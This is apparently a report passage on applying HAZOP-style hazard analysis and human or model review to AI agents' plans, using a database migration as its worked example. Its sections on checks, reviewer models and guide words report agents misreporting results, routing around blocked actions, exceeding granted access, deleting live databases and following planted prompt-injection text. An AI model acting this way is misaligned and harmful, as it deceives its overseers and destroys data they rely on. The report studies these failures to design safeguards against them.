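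Replacing an approved plan also takes up the reviewer's time. Local repairs leave less to review again, and they can work well. When Bui and colleagues made one step of each task fail, repairing only the affected part succeeded as often as replanning everything, with 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer calls to the model.

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes treating a new plan as a list of differences from the old one, and keeping earlier results only if their inputs haven't changed. A reviewer can use the same rule. If the agent repairs 400 faulty records in the new database, it has to repeat its comparison of the two databases, but the backup of the old database is still valid because the old database hasn't changed.

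Silent adjustment is harder to deal with, because the agent changes what a step means without announcing a new plan. Suppose the comparison finds 400 records with different dates. The agent runs it again without the dates, finds no differences, and reports that the databases match. The log shows a passed comparison at the right point in the sequence. To detect the change, the company has to approve the exact command and the expected result, and a program has to compare both with what the agent did.

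### Checks before, during and after

Only a check before execution can catch a flaw in the plan before any step takes effect. It can't account for events that happen later, so a long plan also needs checks along the way.

The web agent in *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) rechecks the page before each action and confirms that earlier actions have produced the conditions the next one requires. After acting, it compares the result with the one it expected. If they differ, it stops relying on the rest of the plan, since later steps may depend on the missing result.

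Checking single actions has limits, however. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that monitoring during execution was the most mature way to enforce safety, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences. In one of the studies, blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. This is a single result, and the review gives most of the field's main findings its lowest certainty rating, but it suggests that a blocked agent should sometimes have to stop instead of looking for another way.

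A check can also come after an action has run but before its effects are permanent. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, which holds a database's changes in a provisional state and compares them with the approved ones. In the paper's example, a company approves marking an invoice as paid, but the database automatically adds a notification when this happens. Nobody approved the notification, so EffectMatch cancels both changes. In trials on 12 business tasks, it rejected all 39 combinations of a task and a deliberately introduced fault, and accepted every run without a fault.

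This would prevent many execution errors but not plan flaws, because a harmful change that someone approved would still match. It also can't take back an email or a payment that has already gone out. In those cases, EffectMatch can only record the mismatch and stop the steps that follow.

Reviews of finished work miss a lot. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models the records of 100 real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The models had to identify the decision that the user would want to check, and none scored above 0.52 out of 1. Even a reviewer that always identified the right decision would do so too late to prevent an irreversible deletion.

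### When approval should lapse

EffectMatch ties each approval to one version of the plan, the current state of the task, an expiry time and a single use. If the company blocks the supplier after approving payment of invoice 4711, the approval no longer counts. The same conditions suit the database move, with one more for unexpected results:

| What has changed | Example | What needs new approval |
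|---|---|---|
| The plan | The agent adds a repair of 400 records | The repair, and later steps that depend on it |
| A fact the reviewer relied on | Staff switch the application back to the old database | The deletion |
| The time | The maintenance window closes during copying | All the remaining steps |
| The approval has been used | The deletion command gets no reply, and the agent wants to send it again | The second attempt |
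| The result | The comparison finds differences nobody can explain | The switch and everything after it |

If approval lapsed whenever anything changed, managers would get so many requests that they would stop reading them. The reviewer can avoid this by listing the facts that matter as preconditions and approving some variations in advance. The expanded plan already allows a second backup if the first one fails its test.

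A program outside the agent should decide whether an approval is still valid, since an agent that has misread the situation may also think it has permission to continue. The company needs to decide what the agent may do while it waits. If approval lapses after the agent has stopped writes, customers are locked out until someone answers. So until the switch, the agent should have standing permission to cancel the move and allow writes to the old database again.

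## How well reviewers predict errors

Reviewing a plan in advance helps only if reviewers can predict what will go wrong. Researchers have tested people's predictions since the 1990s, mostly with novices and simple tasks. An analyst working alone typically predicted about half of the errors that users made, along with many that nobody had reported. Fewer studies have tested language models, and most of those used models that are now old.

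### Reliability, validity and the sensitivity index

*Reliability between analysts* is how closely different people's error predictions for the same task agree. *Reliability over time*, or test-retest reliability, is how closely one person's predictions for a task agree on two occasions. *Validity* is how closely the predicted errors match the errors people make. Predictions can be reliable without being valid, for instance if all the analysts overlook the same errors.

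To measure validity, researchers collect a list of errors that really happened and compare it with the analyst's predictions. A *hit* is a predicted error that happened, and a *miss* is one that happened although the analyst did not predict it. A *false alarm* is a predicted error that nobody observed. A *correct rejection* is a possible error that the analyst dismissed and nobody observed. These counts give two rates:

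hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections)

The *sensitivity index* combines them:

sensitivity index = (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2.

A perfect analyst scores 1. An analyst who predicts every possible error scores 0.5, because the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 1. An analyst who predicts nothing also scores 0.5, because both rates are 0. A score of 0.7 is therefore less than halfway from useless (0.5) to perfect (1).

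The formula also helps check claims that mention only hits. Suppose a reviewer has a hit rate of 0.88 and an index of 0.66. Doubling the index gives 1.32, so the false-alarm rate is 0.88 + 1 − 1.32 = 0.56, which means the reviewer predicted more than half of the possible errors that nobody made.

### Buying a chocolate bar

In 1998 Stanton and Stevenage asked novices to use SHERPA to predict the errors people make at a vending machine. Stanton and Baber report in *Validating TAFEI* (2005) that the novices' sensitivity index was between 0.73 and 0.76, with a false-alarm rate of around 20%. The novices' reliability over time was lower, at 0.32 to 0.65.

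Stanton and Baber ran a similar test of TAFEI, their method of modelling a device as a series of states. They asked 72 students to predict the errors people would make when buying a 24p chocolate bar from a vending machine with a 50p coin. All the students had two hours of teaching on human error. Half then relied on their own judgement, while the other half had an extra hour on TAFEI and were given a task analysis and a diagram of the machine's states. The researchers compared the predictions with 75 purchases by customers who didn't know anyone was watching, and who made 11 types of error.

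The TAFEI group predicted 39% of the error types and the others predicted 25%. The groups did not differ significantly in false alarms. A structured method seems to help, although the extra hour and the diagrams may explain some of the advantage.

The TAFEI group repeated the exercise twice at weekly intervals. By then they had seen which errors the customers made, but they still predicted only 49%. Their index scores correlated at 0.46 between the first and second attempts and 0.67 between the second and third. These correlations measure how consistently the same students did well, not whether they predicted the same errors each time, which matters more to someone relying on the worksheet.

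TAFEI's clearest advantage was its low number of false alarms. Its users raised an average of 1.5 each, compared with 15.4 in the SHERPA study. SHERPA lists up to ten error modes for each action, and novices tend to keep too many of them as a precaution.

### Eight analysts and 46 pilots

The most detailed evidence comes from Harris and colleagues, who had eight engineering graduates, none of them experts in aviation or human factors, apply SHERPA to the automatic landing at New Orleans. The graduates did the analysis twice, four weeks apart, and the researchers compared the results with errors that 46 airline pilots had reported in a questionnaire.

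Together, the analysts predicted 52 of the 57 types of error that the pilots reported. By the counts in the results table, the average analyst found only 55% of the errors on the first attempt, with a false-alarm rate of 19%, and 65% on the second, with a false-alarm rate of 22%. Harris and colleagues describe the index for a single analyst as about 0.6, but the averages in their table are 0.68 for the first attempt and 0.71 for the second.

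The index can hide large differences between analysts. These two had the same score on their second attempt:

| | Analyst 4 | Analyst 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 98 of 104 (94%) | 71 of 104 (68%) |
| False alarms | 116 of 269 (43%) | 42 of 269 (16%) |
| Sensitivity index | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A company about to delete a database should prefer analyst 4, because losing the records would be far worse than having to dismiss 74 extra false alarms. For a routine plan that runs every hour, analyst 8's shorter list might be more useful. The index weights both rates equally, so a company should ask for each one separately.

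Reliability over time was about 0.7, which Harris and colleagues call moderate. That figure probably refers to the predictions themselves, because the analysts' index scores on the two occasions correlate at only about 0.3. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only eight people.

### Comparisons between methods

Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting pilot error*, compared SHERPA, Human Error HAZOP, HEIST and HET, with 37 students as analysts. Those using HET made the most accurate predictions, which is a little surprising because HET is the simplest of the four and Harris and colleagues had earlier called SHERPA the best method available. However, the group that ran the test had also developed HET. They built it around pilots' errors, so it might not be the most accurate method for tasks outside the cockpit.

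The main evidence on STPA comes from *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022), which compared it with two other methods that examine whole systems, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. Participants applied their method on two occasions. All three methods had weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them. STPA's users identified the most risks but were no more accurate. This is a reason to be cautious about comparisons that only count the scenarios each method finds, as several comparisons of STPA with HAZOP do.

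"Weak to moderate" may sound worse than the SHERPA results only because the measures differ. In a separate paper, *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which chance is 0, whereas chance is 0.5 on the index used for SHERPA. One of the SHERPA analysts scored 0.72 on that index at the first attempt, and the same counts give a Matthews coefficient of 0.41, which a reader could easily mistake for a worse result.

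Good evidence on any of these methods is scarce. In 1999, two researchers challenged ergonomics specialists to prove that their methods worked. More than twenty years later, Salmon, Read and colleagues wrote in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* that developers of methods for whole systems had done little to respond.

### Problems with the yardstick

All of these scores depend on lists of "real" errors, and those lists have serious gaps. Harris and colleagues asked pilots whether they had ever made each error or knew a colleague who had. Pilots can't report errors they never noticed, so a prediction counted as a false alarm may be correct. The researchers themselves wrote that no pilot had reported it *yet*. An error that most pilots admitted to also counts the same as one that a single pilot mentioned.

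The questionnaire was also weak because the researchers compiled most of its questions from the same task analysis that they gave to the analysts. They added errors from observation flights and interviews and left space for pilots to write in others, but people mostly answer the questions they are given. An error that the task analysis left out was less likely to appear in either the predictions or the answers, so the analysts were less likely to be penalized for missing it, which probably raised the hit rate.

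Every reviewer was also given a finished task analysis, so none of them had to do one of the hardest parts of the job. Their predictions would probably have agreed less if each had to write their own analysis.

In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared participants' results with an expert analysis that two of the researchers had written and other specialists had reviewed. This measures agreement with experts, who may miss the same risks as the participants. Specialists who looked at the false alarms concluded that some might be credible risks that the expert analysis had missed.

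Correct rejections cause a subtler problem, because their number depends on how many possible errors the method lists. The SHERPA analyst with an index of 0.72 had 66 false alarms among 269 possible errors that nobody reported. If the method had listed another 269 errors, so far-fetched that the analyst dismissed them at once, the false-alarm rate would have halved and the index would have risen to 0.78, even though the predictions were the same.

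The false-alarm rate has no fixed meaning for an agent's extraneous actions, because nobody can list them all. The share of predictions that prove credible is easier to interpret because it doesn't involve correct rejections. In the last example, 71 of the analyst's 137 predictions (52%) matched an error pilots had reported.

Results from novices are still relevant, because Harris and colleagues wanted a method that test pilots could use without being experts in human error, and many companies will likewise have non-experts reviewing agent plans. Experts may do much better. In a 1996 study, two experts using TAFEI on London Underground ticket machines had an index of about 0.8, but two people are too few to confirm this. Stanton and Baber doubt that a novice could successfully analyse a complex system.

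None of these studies tested a full HAZOP team on a plant procedure, so the hit rate of a procedural HAZOP remains unknown. The closest test was the students' use of Human Error HAZOP.

### Combining several people's predictions

Pooling the predictions of several analysts usually improves them. Dallat and colleagues found that individuals performed poorly, but validity rose significantly when the researchers combined each group's analyses. Stanton and colleagues pooled predictions from analysts who had used different methods. The combined predictions were more accurate than those from SHERPA, HEIST or Human Error HAZOP, but not those from HET.

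Harris and colleagues report an index of about 0.9 for their eight analysts together, based on 52 hits and only four false alarms. This figure is hard to trust because each analyst working alone had between 27 and 116 false alarms. Combining the analysts' lists can't remove false alarms, so the pooled and individual tables must count different things. The jump in the index is therefore not good evidence for using several analysts, though the 52 errors they found together still are.

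What pooling does depends on the rule for combining predictions. Suppose eight analysts each find 55% of real errors and have a false-alarm rate of 19%, as the SHERPA analysts did on average, and suppose they make their mistakes independently:

| Keep a prediction if it comes from | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only analyst | 55% | 19% | 0.68 |
| Any of the eight | 99.8% | 81% | 0.59 |
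| At least three of the eight | 91% | 18% | 0.87 |
| At least five of the eight | 48% | 1% | 0.73 |

A team that keeps everything anyone suggests would find almost every error, but it would also record most of the harmless possibilities. Requiring a simple majority is too strict and would miss more errors than one analyst would. A HAZOP meeting may work a little like the third row, since one person raises a deviation and the others discuss whether it is credible.

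Real analysts don't miss errors independently of one another. All eight SHERPA analysts missed the same five of the 57 errors. If their misses were independent, all eight would miss fewer than 1 error in 500. The analysts had the same training and task analysis, and some errors are hard to foresee. An operator who knows the equipment would probably add more to such a group than another graduate.

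### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model can fill in a worksheet in minutes. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the same equipment diagram and instructions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, and to versions of Llama and Gemini. They judged the models' worksheets against an expert's.

All four models' worksheets scored above 86% on a measure of similarity to the expert's, but only 19 to 37% of the scenarios were valid. A worksheet can be full of the right terms, such as high pressure, blocked valves and alarms, and still connect them in ways that make no sense. A company testing a model as a reviewer should therefore have someone who knows the system judge each scenario.

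Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate, only about 13 of those would be worth discussing, and a reviewer would have to pick them out from the rest. The safeguards the models suggested were also mainly procedural. For an agent, that would mean suggesting another instruction where removing a permission would work better.

The test involved a diagram of equipment, not a procedure, and newer models would probably do better. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) tried more elaborate prompts, with worked examples and several stages of reasoning, on a portable system that produces drinking water. Experts on the system judged the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The aim was to help people with the early stages of a HAZOP, a more realistic use than replacing the team.

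### Finding faults in an agent's work

In other tests, a model has to find the faulty step in a record of what an agent did. This should be easier than predicting an error, because the record contains the evidence, but models from early 2025 were still poor at it. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had people mark 841 errors in 148 records of agents searching for information or fixing software, then tested eight models: GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and two versions of Llama 4.

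Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it correctly identified both the location and the type of only 18% of errors in the search tasks and 5% in the software tasks. Finding the location alone was easier, at 55% and 24%. Three of the eight models couldn't process the software records because they were too long, and scores generally fell as records got longer. Nearly every model identified none of the cases where the agent had lost track of earlier information or instructions. Current models can handle much longer texts, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

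*Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem closer to reviewing a plan. The reviewers, which were language models, had to classify any error in an agent's next action before it ran, such as a repeated action or an unmet precondition. Given only instructions, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 were right in 2 to 48% of cases, depending on the task. Choosing at random among the six error types would do better than 2%, so the models probably used some labels in a different sense from the people who defined them.

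A small trained program was right in 62 to 93% of cases, and even a simple classifier based on word frequencies usually beat the language models. Both had learned from many labelled runs of the same kind of task. A company could collect such runs if its agents do similar jobs every day, but it would have none for a job done once every ten years, such as moving its database.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested whether reviewers can tell a faulty run from a sound one. The setting was a simulated customer-support desk. A program took correct runs and put a single fault into each, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was entitled to it. The test used 300 faulty runs, 100 sound ones and two small, older models:

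| Reviewer | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, told to check each step | 86% | 0% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, shown only the request and the final reply | 61% | 33% | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check each step | 99% | 100% | 0.50 |

Llama's 99% is misleading because the model flagged almost every run it reviewed. The second row is misleading for a similar reason. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged, so a reviewer who saw only the reply could not detect them. The model still flagged 34 to 76% of each kind, but it flagged the matching sound runs just as often.

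Seeing every step let Qwen catch all 200 faults of these four kinds. It was poor at noticing when the agent had added a false promise to an otherwise correct reply. In one case the agent told a customer that it had also cancelled a subscription when it had not. Qwen checked the steps, found nothing wrong with them and passed the run. In the database plan, the same mistake would be to confirm that the agent followed every step without checking the final report's claim that the backup had been tested.

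Recent models can review actions accurately when they judge only a few at a time. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, found that six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, separated faulty planned actions from sound ones much better when they read one or two actions at a time than when they read eight. With eight, the models also rejected most of the sound actions.

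### When the reviewers share a model

Mohammadi had Qwen review each case three times and took the majority vote, which cost three times as much as a single review and brought no measurable gain. All three reviews missed 32 of the 42 false promises that the vote missed. Flagging a case after even one adverse review worked better, raising detection of false promises from 16 to 36%, with false alarms on 2% of sound runs.

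Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

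*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shared mistakes are more common among models with the same developer or underlying design. They are also more common among more accurate models, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models from different companies, including their more advanced versions, also shared errors when grading written work.

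These studies covered legal questions, general knowledge and grading, so they don't measure how often two models would overlook the same hazard. But their findings probably apply to hazard reviews too.

It is probably worse for a reviewer to share a model with the planner than with another reviewer. If the planner wrongly takes the backup tool's "verified" to mean that a restore was tested, a reviewer based on the same model will quite likely make the same mistake and approve the plan. Earlier research cited in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) also found that models tend to prefer their own output. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that the plan is safe, because a shared mistake produces no contradiction to notice.

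In the one small test of a model reviewing its own work, Mohammadi had Qwen handle 60 support cases and then review them. A rule-based checker found that Qwen had stopped too early in 13 cases. Qwen flagged only six of these, along with four of the 47 cases that the checker passed, which gives an index of 0.69, about the same as a newly trained SHERPA analyst. It had caught 44 of 50 early stops that Mohammadi had inserted into cases. Its lower detection rate on its own early stops may be partly because they were harder to spot, but no other model reviewed the same cases to test this.

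A reviewing model from a different developer is a sensible minimum, but giving the reviewer different information may help more. Even a strong model that reads only the agent's plan and summary can't find the nightly job that writes to the old database, but a much weaker one with the server's connection log might. For an irreversible step such as the deletion, one objection from any reviewer should be enough to send the plan to a person, because a majority vote can discard the only correct warning.

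## Adapting guide words to plans written by AI agents

Guide words prompt reviewers to consider hazards they might otherwise overlook, even with the right information. The guide words of procedural HAZOP come from plants where people open valves and start pumps. Most also suit an agent that runs commands, but several need a new meaning, and some common agent failures have no guide word.

### Earlier adaptations

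*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016) adapts guide words for robots, and its method is the closest to reviewing an agent plan. It applies guide words to each message between a person and a robot, such as a patient pulling on the handles of a walking aid to stand up. The guide words have separate meanings for a message's order, timing, sender and receiver, condition, and contents. AI agents also make two of the errors these guide words describe. "Other than", applied to a condition, can mean that the robot judges the condition true when it is false, and "more than" can mean that the robot sends a message more often than intended.

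For each of three robots, one analyst did most of the work in less than half a month. An analyst using the method identified every hazard from an earlier workshop and some new ones, but had probably taken part in that workshop too, so this was not an independent test. The share of message deviations that analysts found meaningful ranged from 4% to 42%. Different analysts studied different robots, so differences between the analysts or between the robots could explain the range.

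*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP to machine learning, using the example of an underwater robot that finds its own dock. It examines the whole robot, the development of its image-recognition model, and the inside of that model. "Less" and "more" refer to amounts of data, and "part of" to an incomplete structure, definition or setting. The new guide words are "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data people cannot label) and "perturbed" (for data an attacker has altered). "Perturbed" is the most useful addition, since "wrong" is close to the standard guide word "other than", and "incomplete" to "part of". The analysis concerns how developers build a model, not a sequence of actions the model plans.

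Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, proposes the guide words "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift" for a driverless factory vehicle, which might, for example, mistake a reflective floor for open space. In Hollnagel's terms these are mostly causes, so they belong in the cause column of a worksheet. Chambers, who works for HSE, also multiplies the failure probabilities of four safeguards to estimate one collision in a million years. Chambers notes that one safeguard, an AI fault detector, might share the navigation system's weaknesses. If the two always failed together, collisions would be ten times as likely.

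*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) matches twelve causes of human error with equivalents in agents. The equivalent of fatigue is a task that needs more context than the agent can process, and that of pressure is putting speed ahead of accuracy. The paper also mentions a tool labelled "deliver pizza" that actually fires a cannon, a hazard that a reviewer could not see in a plan. It suggests that before acting, an agent should work out what would happen if one of its actions failed.

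### The original guide words, one by one

| Guide word | Does it carry over? | Example in an agent plan |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Yes | No step reverses a temporary change |
| Skip | Yes | The agent leaves out a step, and may still report it as done |
| Part of | With a new meaning | One command covers five files but fails after three |
| More | With a new meaning | The command affects too many objects, or a payment is too large |
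| Less | With a new meaning | The agent reads only the first page of a result, or a tool cuts its output short |
| Out of sequence | Yes, if it includes "early" and "late" | The agent asks for approval after acting |
| As well as | With a new meaning | The command automatically sets off something else, such as an email |
| Other than | With a new meaning | The agent runs the right command in the wrong environment or account |
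| Reverse | Only for steps with a direction | The agent grants access when it should withdraw it |

"More" and "less" are useful for amounts and for how much a command covers. They have little use in their physical sense, because a command to delete a file either runs or doesn't, whereas an operator can turn a valve too far. In customer-service tests by Rabanser and colleagues, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Wang and colleagues describe a Google coding agent, Antigravity, that was supposed to clear one project's cache (its temporary files) but deleted an entire drive partition.

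The guide word "part of" is more useful for agents' plans than for plant procedures, because a single software command can act on two million records and stop halfway.

Order deserves particular attention because Rabanser and colleagues found that agents repeating a task chose similar actions each time but varied the order more. A plan that went well in one rehearsal may therefore run in a different order when it is carried out for real. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, studied 861 problem reports about software for building agent workflows. Some were about requests for human approval that came at the wrong point, or before any agent had produced something to approve.

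An "other than" deviation is dangerous because the command itself can look normal. A Cursor coding agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy used for testing, when it deleted the live database of the company PocketOS, along with the backups, in about nine seconds.

### Five additions

Five more prompts cover documented failures that the original guide words leave out or make easy to miss. The total is thirteen, counting "other than" and "reverse" as one. The combined set is original to this report. It is not a published standard, and nobody has tested it.

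| Addition | What the reviewer considers | Documented failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | What if the agent does this twice, or never stops? | A loop between agents cost $47,000 on a job that should have cost under $50 (Chen and colleagues) |
| Based on a false or outdated reading | What does the agent believe at this point, and what if it is wrong? | Workflows read shared data before another step had written it (Chen and colleagues) |
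| Wider than authorised | What else does the agent's access allow? | The PocketOS agent used an access token issued for managing domain names, which also permitted deletions (Wang and colleagues) |
| Prompted by text the agent read | Could an email, web page or file have led to this step? | Planted instructions led an agent to publish private files from GitHub (Doshi and colleagues) |
| Cannot be undone | What would it take to restore the earlier state? | Antigravity's deletion bypassed the recycle bin, and recovery largely failed (Wang and colleagues) |

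"Repeated" is already in Human Error HAZOP and several other methods, and agents' retries make it more important.

"Wider than authorised" overlaps with "more" and "as well as", but those guide words focus on what the agent might do, while this one also covers access that no step needs. For example, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. This let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes, and it took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. In 261 of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues studied (38%), a system reached further or did more than the user had asked, which made this the most common of their 12 failure modes. However, the study's incidents were all publicised ones, and in about two-thirds of the 261 the user was involved at every stage.

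"Prompted by text" matters wherever outsiders can write something the agent will read. This includes the customer database, because customers may have typed anything into their own records.

"Cannot be undone" is worth considering first, because whether a step can be undone determines how much attention the rest of the step deserves. It is not a deviation, however, since it can be true of a step that goes exactly to plan.

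### A worksheet for steps 7 and 8

The worksheet applies to the plan as corrected in the review's first pass. The company has stopped writes by locking the old database, and before customers return, the agent tests that a customer can save a change. The deletion follows the six-field form, with its seven-day wait and the manager's approval.

**Step 7: switch the application over**

| Guide word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Recommendation |
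|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | The application keeps using the old database | It reads the new setting only when it restarts | Customers cannot save changes | The save test | None |
| Part of | One of four servers keeps the old address | It was restarting at the time | Some customers get errors | The save test, if it reaches that server | Test every server |
| Out of sequence | The agent switches before the comparison ends | The maintenance window is closing | Customers may find records missing | The written order, which is only an instruction | Block the switch until the comparison passes |
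| As well as | The new system emails a welcome to two million customers | It treats copied records as new customers | Complaints; nobody can recall the emails | None | Turn off outgoing messages until a person has checked the system |
| Other than | The agent connects the application to the rehearsal copy | The old address is still in its notes | Customers' changes go into a database that the company will discard | None, because the save test passes | Have a program compare the address in use with the approved one |
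| Repeated | The agent switches twice | It gets no reply | A second restart causes a short interruption | Setting the same address again changes nothing | None |
| False or outdated reading | The agent relies on a comparison that is no longer true | An administrator unlocked the old database to correct a record | The correction is missing from the new database | None | Compare again just before the switch |
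| Wider than authorised | The agent can change every application's settings | The company has no narrower login | A wrong name could disconnect payroll | Instructions | Provide a command that changes only this setting |
| Prompted by text | The agent also changes the reporting server | An old note in the settings file says to do so | Reports use the wrong data | None | Reject changes outside the approved plan |
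| Cannot be undone | Switching back would lose new changes | Customers start using the new database | The company may have to choose between a faulty system and lost changes | The save test | Record new changes so that the old database can catch up |

**Step 8: delete the old database**

| Guide word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | The old database remains | The manager never answers the request for approval | Private data stays on an ageing server | None | Send the manager a weekly reminder |
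| Part of | Customers' scanned documents remain | They are in a separate file store | The company wrongly believes it has erased them | None | Name the file store in the plan |
| More | The agent deletes every database whose name starts with "customers" | It uses a pattern instead of the full name | The live database goes too | The exact name in the plan | Have the servers reject patterns in delete commands |
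| Out of sequence | The agent deletes before today's backup passes its test | It takes "backup complete" for a pass | A later fault could leave no usable copy of recent changes | The written precondition | Have a program check the test result |
| As well as | The old database's backups disappear with it | The hosting service stores them together | Nobody can restore the old records | None | Keep a copy elsewhere, out of the agent's reach |
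| Other than | The agent deletes the live database | It has mixed up the two names | Customers lose service, and their changes since the last backup | The manager's approval of the exact name | Lock the live database against deletion |
| Repeated | The agent sends the command twice | It gets no reply | If someone has restored the database meanwhile, it goes again | An instruction not to resend | Make each approval valid for one command |
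| False or outdated reading | The agent concludes that nothing uses the database | A monthly report was not due that week | The report fails | The 90-day backup | Take the database offline for five weeks first |
| Wider than authorised | The agent can delete any database | It has an administrator's login | A mistake over names could destroy other teams' data | Instructions | Give it permission to delete this database only |
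| Prompted by text | The agent deletes the database on the second day | It reads an instruction that a customer typed into a record | The company loses its quickest way back | The seven-day rule, if the agent obeys it | Have the server enforce the date and the approval |
| Cannot be undone | No command reverses the deletion | Deletion is permanent | Recovery is slow, and impossible once the backup expires | The 90-day backup | Check for any legal duty to keep the records |

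The remaining guide words add nothing here. For instance, "more" and "less" make no sense for a single address, and the first pass already covered "missing".

The "other than" row for step 7 is easy to overlook because the test meant to catch a bad switch would pass. For step 8, the agent could be given permission to delete one named database, once, after the seventh day and the manager's approval. Provided that it names the right database, this permission would prevent the deviations in five of the eleven rows: "more", "other than", "repeated", "wider than authorised" and "prompted by text". It also acts in advance, which matters because nobody can step in during a nine-second deletion.

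### Which steps get the full set

At seven steps an hour, a human team cannot review everything that agents propose. If a company's agents write 200 ten-step plans a day, reviewing them all would take about 286 hours of meetings a day, or 36 teams working full time. Tew and Bridges rank plant procedures by hazard and complexity, and a company can rank the steps of agent plans in much the same way:

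| Kind of step | Review |
|---|---|
| Irreversible or far-reaching, or changes permissions, backups or checks | All thirteen prompts, with a person involved |
| Reversible, but involves shared data, several systems or a complicated order | "Not performed" and "performed wrong" |
| Reversible, and affects only the agent's own working files | None, if software confines the agent to those files |

Assigning steps to rows takes some judgement. The announcement of the maintenance window can't be retracted, but a mistake in it would do little harm, so it doesn't need thirteen prompts. Reading a file changes nothing, but the agent in the GitHub case read private files and then published them, so a step that reads confidential data should move up a row if the agent can also send data out.

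Software can apply part of the ranking. Doshi and colleagues propose four kinds of rules: those that block an action, require it, allow it without confirmation, or require a person to confirm it. For the database move, the software could block delete commands that contain patterns, require a restore test after every backup, let the agent read table names without confirmation, and require the manager to confirm the deletion.

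A program can also check a workflow for known faults. Chen and colleagues built one that found 84% of the bugs in a test based on 135 faulty workflows. It took 0.7 seconds per workflow, and 91% of its warnings were correct. It works on workflows written in code, so someone would have to translate an agent's plan from ordinary English before the program could check it. Finding about three-quarters of the reported bugs also required facts beyond the layout of the steps, such as what a step may do or how the software combines two simultaneous changes.

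### Keeping reviewers attentive

Wang and colleagues warn that approval can become a rubber stamp, and that it can also be absent for the one action that matters.

Language models can add to reviewers' workload. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends walking trails, and ended up with 1,159 hazards for under $2. Reading them at a minute each would take more than 19 hours. Merging similar hazards under human supervision left 50, which would take under an hour. Reviewers should get the merged list, with the originals available, because two hazards that look alike may need different safeguards.

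A company can check whether its reviewers are still paying attention by occasionally giving them a plan that can't run and has a known fault, such as a deletion aimed at the live database. If they approve the plan, they probably have too much to read.

### Reusing worksheets

Many jobs recur, and a team can review a fixed workflow for such a job once instead of reviewing a new plan each time. Of the 35 developers in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), seven had users confirm or revise the agent's actions, nine restricted the data and tools it could use, and one had replaced a flexible agent with a predefined workflow. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) proposes a shared store of tested workflows, so that careful engineering doesn't have to be repeated for every request. Such a store could keep a completed worksheet with each workflow.

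Worksheets copied from plan to plan, however, would be hard to update. According to *FAOPs* (2026), a bank may have thousands of agent procedures, many containing the same client lookup or compliance check, and staff must apply each new rule by hand in every copy. It is better to keep one worksheet for "delete a database" and link it to every plan that includes that step. This also helps with rare jobs, since a company that moves its customer database once in ten years may still delete other databases every month and can reuse the same deletion worksheet for the move.

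A worksheet can go out of date even if the plan stays the same. The team should review it when a tool, a permission or the agent's model changes, and after any incident. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models are still sensitive to harmless rewording of their instructions, so recurring jobs should also use standard wording.

### Reviewing without experienced operators

A HAZOP team relies on experienced operators, but nobody has experience with a plan that an agent has just written. Bellay and colleagues note that agents can have trouble describing their own actions, so asking the agent is a poor substitute for that experience.

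Some of the knowledge exists elsewhere. The database manager may know about the monthly report, and logs of earlier moves may show which steps overran. Rehearsals help too, but the team needs several because the agent may not perform the steps in the same order each time.

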